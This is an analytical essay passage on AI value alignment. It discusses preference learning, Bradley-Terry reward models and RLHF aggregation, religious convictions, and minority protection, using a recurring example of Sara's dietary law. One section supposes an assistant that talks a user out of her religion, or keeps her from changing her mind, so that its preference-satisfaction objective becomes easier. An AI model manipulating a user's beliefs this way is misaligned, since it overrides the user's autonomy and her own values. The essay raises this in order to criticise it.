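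Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the robot model how limited time and attention lead people to make mistakes, and give more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought. Some assumption like this is necessary because behaviour alone fits too many explanations. They cite a result that even a bias towards simple explanations can't rule out that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences.

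They also object to the common practice of scoring each step of a machine's behaviour and adding up the scores. If the description of a step doesn't mention an earlier promise, the score can't reward keeping it. World states have the same problem, and a utility function over whole histories solves it. But such a function can fit any behaviour. For example, someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may prefer apples, or may want exactly that sequence of purchases.

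A ranking also omits the reasons behind it. A robot with only Sara's ranking of the meals on her list can't predict what she would think of lab-grown meat. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. Sara first judges each meal by the law and, separately, by comfort, then weighs these judgements against each other as far as she can, and finally chooses.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences mix people's values with addictions, passing fashions and social pressure. Economists have tried to "launder" preferences by leaving out choices people make when addicted or misinformed. Edelman and colleagues reply that economists must first decide which conditions distort a choice, and that the preferences themselves don't settle this.

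A defender of Russell can accept most of this. A robot can use a model of Sara's reasons to predict her preferences about new meals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want to keep preferences, which they regard as evidence of people's values. The objection is strongest against systems that learn only a ranking.

### Richer models, and a Christian girl's decision

Designers can also write values down in words, but Edelman and colleagues think verbal descriptions are too loose. For example, if an AI system is instructed to "be helpful" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, it could give the answers, refuse, or explain the ideas without answering, and all three responses would fit the instruction.

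One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence. One possible restriction is that a value must be part of living well, which excludes mere means such as wealth. Another is that a rule counts as a norm only if a community accepts it. A model might also include criteria for when one value improves on another, for example by correcting an omission. Proponents admit that such models are still mostly theoretical.

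One example from Edelman and colleagues is a project that asked people how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Asking for preferences might only divide people over which advice she should get. Asking for written principles might produce what they call ideological blanket statements, such as "follow Biblical teachings". The project's interviews instead asked people to reflect on what someone should pay attention to when making such a choice.

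This may well uncover agreement that slogans hide. But a believer who says "follow Biblical teachings" may mean exactly that. Sara might think she owes God obedience whether or not it makes her life go better. A model that accepts only parts of living well as values would then leave out her main reason for going hungry. Edelman and colleagues want their restrictions to be neutral about which values people hold, but this one favours people who see religion as part of a flourishing life.

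### How common the economic assumptions are

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers understand the values they want AI to follow. The team chose four influential papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 that dealt seriously with value alignment. At least two researchers on the team read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about it.

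| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between readers on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Lets preferences stand in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Doesn't say which group's values to follow | 91% | 80% |
| Treats values as unchanging | 53% | 51% |

The last figure is unreliable because the readers disagreed about half the time. The figures for preferences and utility maximisation are more reliable, but the way Smart and colleagues chose the papers probably raised them. Three of the four starting papers are about training AI on human preferences or feedback, so papers that cite them are likely to use similar methods. The survey is good evidence that researchers in this branch seldom explain what they mean by values, but weaker evidence about alignment research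 as a whole.

Smart and colleagues also argue that anyone who adopts this framework must believe that values are individual, static and reducible to a single kind, and they describe economic theory as assuming that people are entirely self-interested. This criticism is too strong for VNM utility, which needn't be selfish and may change over time. But a single utility function does require people to be able to compare their concerns, which Sartre's student couldn't do.

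### An assistant that could change what Sara wants

Satisfying human preferences is a problematic goal for a machine that can influence them. Suppose an assistant can find Sara a dinner she likes on 60% of evenings while she keeps her religious dietary law, but on 95% if she gives it up. If its goal is to satisfy whatever preferences she has at the time, it has a reason to talk her out of her religion. If its goal is to satisfy the preferences she has today, it has a reason to keep her from ever changing her mind. Russell acknowledges the problem but leaves it open.

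Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant incomplete preferences. It would rank two possible futures only if Sara gave it the same instructions at the same times in both. When she asked for a permitted dinner, it would look for the best one. But it would have no preference between a future in which she asks for permitted dinners and one in which she asks for something easier to find, so it would have no reason to steer her toward the easier request. They reject the second thesis partly because it would rule out such designs. They also say it is still unclear how to build this into large systems.

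In place of the third thesis, they propose that a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. It wouldn't assume it knows what its user wants, or pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. It would help Sartre's student find out about the boats and his mother's rent, and leave the decision to him. It would also recognise that a person's values can take priority over what she asks for at the moment, and would refuse to help her harm others.

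The third of these norms is the difficult one. If Sara comes home exhausted and asks for the forbidden meal, a good assistant might remind her of her religious law, and she may be grateful in the morning. But if she has been losing her faith for months, the reminder is an intrusion. The assistant can't tell from the request which situation she is in, and the ideal of a good assistant doesn't settle what it should do, so Russell's advice to stay uncertain and ask is still useful.

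### Agreed norms instead of a sum

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the fourth thesis for practical as well as moral reasons. Working out and satisfying everyone's combined preferences would take an infeasible amount of computation. No company or government able to build a machine that did this would have an incentive to make it impartial, and whoever built it would hold enormous power.

They would rather have many AI systems, each following norms that the people it affects have negotiated for its job, as self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road. These norms can overrule a majority. For instance, even if most users would enjoy a system that reproduces copyrighted stories, the copyright holders might have a veto.

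Russell's right to life fits this approach better than it fits a sum of preferences. People who negotiate the rules for powerful machines can insist on not being killed for someone else's religion, and nobody has to show that the victim's preferences outweigh the believers'.

One worry is that people won't agree on which norms AI systems should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that designers can often use norms that people would agree to if they negotiated, and that each person can have her own norms where a system hardly affects anyone else. They hope that people will at least accept minimal safety standards in the remaining cases.

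Separate assistants would work well for Sara and Tom if both accept that each may choose their own food. But if Sara thinks Tom's meal wrongs the whole community, she will think his assistant seriously affects other people. The agreement they would reach in a hypothetical negotiation then depends on which of their demands we consider reasonable. Still, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are probably right that norms are easier to agree on than a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. Sara and Tom could agree that each person's assistant should cook what its owner asks for, without agreeing about God or about whose wish is stronger.

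### Does alignment research ignore religion?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, an atheist, argues in *The religion problem in AI alignment* that researchers who want AI to share human values overlook religion, although over 80% of people are religious to some degree. He thinks this is because many of the researchers are atheists who rarely think about religion.

Miller claims that AI may be unable to serve a devout person's most important preference. A Christian or Muslim may want above all to reach heaven, and a machine gets no reward signal from the afterlife to learn from. One Christian replied that she cares much less about heaven than about glorifying God on earth. But even when someone does care most about heaven, Miller confuses a preference with a reward. A machine can learn from Sara's words and choices that she would give up a great deal for a better chance of heaven, though it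 can't learn from them which acts would improve that chance.

The machine therefore needs a probability that God gave the law, and it matters whose probability it uses. Sara's own utility for the forbidden meal was 8 − *qD*, or −25, with a probability *q* of 75% that God gave the law and a cost of disobedience *D* of 44. A sceptical machine that accepted her *D* but used a *q* of 5% would get

8 − 0.05 × 44 = 5.8.

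That is higher than the 5 for a permitted meal, so the machine would cook forbidden food for her own good. Russell wants machines to predict which life a person would prefer, but this could mean the life she would prefer given her own beliefs or the one she would prefer if she were better informed.

Miller's readers disagreed about this. One of them, Wei Dai, had the opposite worry, that AI might lock people into their present religious beliefs because they seem to value faith. He wants AI to encourage good reasoning, which he expects would eventually lead people to give up false beliefs. He distinguishes this from indoctrinating them with particular conclusions, but concedes that nobody yet understands good reasoning well enough to encourage it this way.

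Miller answered that a machine that promotes improved values is no longer aligned with the values people have, and that in practice powerful elites would choose the improvements. Believers would also disagree about what good reasoning is, since some put revelation above observation.

One way to reduce the disagreement is to distinguish informing Sara from acting as if she had already changed her mind. If the robot knows that a label is wrong, it should tell her, because she wants to know what is in her food. If she asks, it could also tell her about a historian's evidence that a sacred text is a forgery. But until she accepts that evidence, it should plan her dinners using her probability, not its own. This distinction doesn't help with choices for a whole town, where people's probabilities conflict.

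Another reader thought that taking religion into account would not change alignment research, because most of it is about understanding how AI systems work internally and getting them to follow instructions. That may be true of such research, but people also ask AI systems for advice, and by 2026 several groups were measuring how religion figures in the answers.

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) tested whether AI models mention religion when people ask about matters such as grief, forgiveness and marriage. According to *JaleesBench* (2026), the study covered 27 models and 150 questions, and the models brought up religion less often than the people surveyed expected. They mentioned it more readily when answering abstract questions about existence than in practical situations, where a law like Sara's applies. Even non-religious respondents considered religion moderately relevant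 to the questions. The study recommends that an assistant offer a religious perspective as one possibility and ask whether the user wants it, much as Russell's robot would.

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) found that models respond differently to someone thinking of converting from one religion to another than to someone thinking of doing the reverse. The paper doesn't call this bias, because religions differ in how open they are to newcomers and how much they demand of them, and identical responses would ignore those differences.

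*FaithfulBench* (2026) evaluates whether an AI system's advice upholds or undermines a user's professed faith. This differs from satisfying the user's preferences. If Sara wanted help leaving her religion, an assistant that always upheld her professed faith would fail to help her.

*Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026) argues that religious alignment should mean more than matching a user's preferences or representing her community's identity, because a tradition contains scriptures, practices and regional histories whose meaning is in dispute. Suppose Sara asks whether she may eat laboratory-grown meat, and she wants to do what her religion's law requires. An assistant wouldn't satisfy that preference by predicting the answer she would like or reporting what most members of her religion think. It would serve her better by explaining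 the arguments on each side and which authorities accept them.

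## What comparison data record of moral convictions

Developers of language models usually show a person two answers to the same request and ask which is better, rather than asking them to choose between lotteries. If a user wants a stew recipe, for example, one answer might use a stock that Sara's law forbids and the other a permitted one. After collecting many such choices, developers fit a reward model, a program that scores each answer. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers without straying too far from its original behaviour. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

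The scores usually come from a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the scores of two answers, the probability that someone chooses *a* is

e^*r*(*a*) / [e^*r*(*a*) + e^*r*(*b*)].

The predicted chance of choosing *a* depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1 and 88% for a gap of 2. Developers estimate the gap from people's choices. If people pick the first recipe over the second 80 times out of 100, the gap that fits best is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.39.

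The formula also adds the gaps between scores, so if people prefer the second recipe to a third at the same rate, it predicts that 94% will choose the first over the third. Real choices don't have to follow this pattern, so the fitted scores often match them only approximately.

### Choice frequencies instead of lotteries

A reward score resembles a VNM utility in that better answers get higher numbers and the zero is arbitrary. But Sara's VNM utility for going hungry came from a standard gamble, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula uses only how often people choose one option over another. A large gap between two scores means that people almost always chose the higher-scoring option, which could happen even if little was at stake.

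Sara always ranks the three meals the same way. No finite gap between two scores predicts a choice she makes every time, so her scores would grow without limit. We can prevent this by adding a penalty for large scores, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) do in *Distributional Preference Learning*. If we compare all three pairs of meals equally often, the penalised scores put hunger halfway between the other two, because Sara prefers it to one and not to the other. A system that treated these scores as utilities would give hunger 0.5 instead of 0.9. It would then serve Sara a meal with a 60% chance of being permitted, although she refuses even an 80% chance.

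The formula would recover her utilities if she sometimes chose against her preferences, at rates that depended in the right way on the differences in her VNM utilities. Suppose the gap that governs each choice is five times the difference in her VNM utilities. She would then choose the permitted meal over hunger 62% of the time and hunger over the forbidden meal 99% of the time. The fitted gaps would be 0.5 and 4.5, which have the correct ratio of 1 to 9. But the VNM axioms don't imply this pattern, and if someone always follows her preferences, her choices don't show how strong those preferences are.

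### A mild majority against a strong minority

Developers usually pool many people's choices and fit one set of scores to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students with low incomes. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but very bad for the few who need the money.

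The same thing can happen with Sara's recipe. Suppose 80 users slightly prefer the stew with forbidden stock, and 20 users keep Sara's law. We also have to assume that everyone's utilities share a scale, which VNM theory doesn't provide.

| | Forbidden stock | Permitted stock |
|---|---|---|
| Utility for each of the 80 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Utility for each of the 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.48 | 0.6 |
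| Share of choices | 80% | 20% |

The permitted recipe has the higher average utility, but the forbidden one gets the higher score. The 20 users can't give their conviction more weight, because each comparison records only which recipe they chose.

Their conviction would have more influence if everyone were less consistent. Suppose people waver so much that the gap behind each choice is just the difference in utility. The 80 then choose the forbidden recipe about 52% of the time and the 20 choose it 27% of the time. It gets 47% of all choices, so the permitted recipe scores higher. If everyone's gaps are ten times as large, the 20 almost never choose the forbidden recipe, but the 80 choose it 73% of the time, and it wins with 58%. The 20 can't choose it less than 0% of the time, so beyond some point a stronger conviction has almost no further effect.

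With more than two answers, pooled training works like a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, if developers compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by how often users choose them over the other answers, on average. Suppose 60 users like the forbidden stew best, then the permitted stew, then plain rice. Another 40 like the permitted stew best, then rice, then the forbidden stew.

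| Answer | Against forbidden stew | Against permitted stew | Against rice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden stew | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Permitted stew | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rice | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The permitted stew gets the highest score, although a majority prefers the forbidden stew to each alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count. Here this failure helps the minority, but only because the developers included rice, which nobody ranks first. Without the rice, the forbidden stew wins by 60% to 40%.

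The rule also rewards lying. If the 60 users falsely claim to prefer rice to the permitted stew, the average falls to 40% for the permitted stew and rises to 50% for rice, and the forbidden stew wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see which answers divide people. This would flag the forbidden recipe, but it wouldn't reliably show how much each side cares, because even unlimited comparisons can't always identify the answer with the highest average utility. They also warn that giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

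Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much this loss of information can lower average utility. They call the single set of scores the utility function of a "mythical user" who best explains everybody's choices. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Always recommending the forbidden recipe gives a ratio of 0.6/0.48, or 1.25, which is mild.

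The worst cases are much worse. Gölz and colleagues put utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the log-odds of choosing one option over another are *β* times the difference in utility. When each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about *β*/2. With a *β* of 10, some population could therefore have had about five times the average utility it gets. RLHF has a distortion of at least about *β*, and it can grow exponentially with *β* when the trained model has to stay close to the original one.

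An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback keeps the distortion at about *β*/2. When the new model doesn't have to stay close to the original, the method looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in more than half of comparisons. The distortion guarantee is better, but it doesn't help the 20 users when there are only two recipes, because the forbidden one wins 80% of comparisons and this method recommends it too.

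*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes pooled training as a lottery over people. The paper assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answers, and that users ask the same kinds of questions as the developers did. Under these assumptions, the trained model has the same average effect on each person's welfare as a model that answers every question by picking at random one of the people who supplied the comparisons and copying her choice. A model that answered this way would recommend the forbidden recipe four times out of five.

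This differs from the Borda result because the model sometimes gives the lower-scoring answer. If developers push it to always give the highest-scoring one, the 20 users will never get the answer they prefer, which the lottery gives them one time in five. If people choose consistently, the lottery also removes the reason to lie, since misreporting a preference between two answers only raises the chance of getting the worse one.

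When an assistant suggests recipes, it can avoid much of this trouble by asking whether the user keeps a dietary law. But it can't do this when choosing who should receive a donated kidney, because that decision affects many people.

### Several values in one person

Even one person's choices can be hard to interpret. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) considers someone who judges an automated rule by several priorities. Suppose a trolley will kill either her mother or 1,000 strangers. She wants to save her family and also to save as many people as possible, and she may not be able to say which matters more. If the trolley will instead hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich, she has no reason to prefer one over the other.

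If we force her to choose, she might pick each option half the time in both cases. The Bradley-Terry gap is 0 for both, so a developer can't use it to tell a terrible dilemma from a trivial choice. Flanigan and Si instead add up the reasons for each side separately. The two totals might both be 0.5 for the mother and the strangers, and both be 0 for the bag and the sandwich. They call the first case conflict and the second indifference, much as we distinguished Sartre's student from someone who finds two options equally good.

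Flanigan and Si also looked for signs of indecision in 20 earlier interviews about kidney allocation, each covering three choices. Of these interviews, 18 showed at least one sign, and 8 showed signs on at least two choices. But they counted hedging and self-correction, which are common when people think aloud, so the figures may overstate how often people were undecided. In their simulations, learning people's priorities took considerably fewer questions when people could report indecision.

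Comparisons can also miss a priority completely. In an example adapted from the paper, two food parcels can each go to a woman's relative or to a stranger. She gives equality 90% of the weight and family 10%. For her, giving one parcel to each person scores 0.95, giving both to the relative scores 0.1, and giving both to the stranger scores 0.

Now we ask her only about the first parcel. Equality is a reason to give it to the relative if the stranger will get the second parcel, and to the stranger if the relative will. If she gives both possibilities equal weight, these reasons cancel out, and she chooses the relative because she slightly prefers her family. She answers the same way about the second parcel. A developer who fits scores to her answers concludes that both parcels should go to the relative, which is nearly the worst result for her. Asking the same questions again wouldn't help,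 because she would give the same answers if she didn't care about equality at all.

A religious law can have this structure. If Sara's law required her to fast on one day each week, whether she should fast on Tuesday would depend on whether she fasted on any of the other six days. To learn the rule, we would have to compare whole weeks or ask her what the law requires. Flanigan and Si similarly propose asking people directly for their priorities and using the answers to interpret their choices.

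### Kidneys, coins and language models

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares people's moral choices with those of language models from 2024 and 2025. One experiment used 14 choices between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants, and each model answered the series 60 times. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% of answers from eight models. When flipping a coin was an option, people chose it in most scenarios, but the models rarely did.

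Running one model 60 times differs a lot from asking 60 people, because people may disagree with each other even if none of them would change their own answer. Dickerson and colleagues reply that many people may consult the same system, so it matters whether its answers reflect the range of human opinion. That is a good reason to make the comparison, but it doesn't show that a model is more rigid than an individual person.

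Another experiment, with 289 people, covered all 28 pairings of eight patient profiles. People generally gave more weight to youth than to light drinking, but they sometimes chose an older patient over a young one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient whatever the other differences. The models' choices look like the two-number ranking we used for the strict Sara, but most of the people in the study didn't give age such priority.

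Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. With the coin available, the best model's accuracy at predicting new decisions rose from 45% to 66%. The models also began to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

The missed flips may be due more to the data than to the models. The prompts described the patients but not the person deciding, so the models had no information about who was likely to hesitate. A simple decision tree trained on the same data was about as accurate, at 64%.

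### Answers that change

People don't always give the same answer when they face the same moral choice again. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants to choose between kidney patients in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including the same six that appeared twice in every session. The order of the patients and their features changed each time so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, the average rate of inconsistent answers ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the comparison.

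Participants changed their answers more often when the patients' advantages were more evenly balanced. This gives some support to the Bradley-Terry assumption that people waver most when two options are close in value. But participants who considered more features also changed their answers more often, so a small gap in value may partly reflect how complicated someone's reasoning is.

Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable ones. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since nobody can reliably predict an answer that the person wouldn't repeat. But in three of four tests, the least stable group's errors also increased with time since training. Random slips at a constant rate wouldn't cause that increase, so some of these people had probably changed how they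 decided.

Other participants came to rely on fewer features. They might have been tired, or they might have worked out what mattered to them, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. Suppose Sara chooses the permitted meal in eight comparisons out of ten. She may have slipped twice when she was exhausted, or lost her faith before the last two. The Bradley-Terry gap is 1.39 either way. A developer should ignore the slips but not the loss of faith, and would have to ask her which it was. Keswani and colleagues likewise conclude that developers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

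### Limiting the harm to any one person

If developers record who made each choice, they can estimate each person's preferences separately instead of only pooling the data. Wojtowicz and colleagues do this, then look for the model with the highest total welfare that keeps everyone's welfare at or above a chosen floor. They measure welfare relative to a system that picks between two answers at random.

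With our two recipes, pooled training recommends the forbidden stock 80% of the time. Compared with a coin toss, each of the 80 users gains 0.03 and each of the 20 loses 0.3. If nobody may do worse than under a coin toss, the only acceptable policy is the coin toss itself, because any other policy hurts one group.

More questions make more compromises possible. Suppose the system also decides whether to add chilli, which is worth 0.1 to each of the 80 users and nothing to the others. If it always uses the permitted stock and always adds chilli, each of the 80 loses 0.05 on the stock and gains 0.05 on the chilli, breaking even, and each of the 20 gains 0.5.

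The method finds such solutions by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. It can protect a group in the same way, by averaging its members' preferences and setting a floor for the group.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on four sets of human choices, including comparisons of language model answers by 2,387 people. Some of these people did worse than under random choice, both with pooled training and when the system simply maximised total welfare. The floors prevented losses beyond the chosen limit. Higher floors reduced average welfare more, mainly because of a small number of people whose preferences were hard to accommodate without lowering it.

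Copying the choice of a randomly chosen person can be arbitrarily bad for total welfare when a minority has strong preferences and the majority has mild ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues report that this pattern didn't generally arise in their four datasets. This is somewhat reassuring about choices involving kidneys and chatbot answers, but less so about religious convictions, because they estimated the strength of preferences by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to each person's choices. By that measure, someone who always chooses chilli can look as committed as someone who always refuses forbidden stock.

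A floor on total welfare also allows trade-offs that the strict Sara rejects. The system could occasionally recommend forbidden stock and make up for it with better answers to her other questions. Wojtowicz and colleagues' method can include other limits, such as one on how often recipes contain forbidden food. But the designers would have to know that Sara won't accept compensation, which they can't learn from her choices between two recipes.
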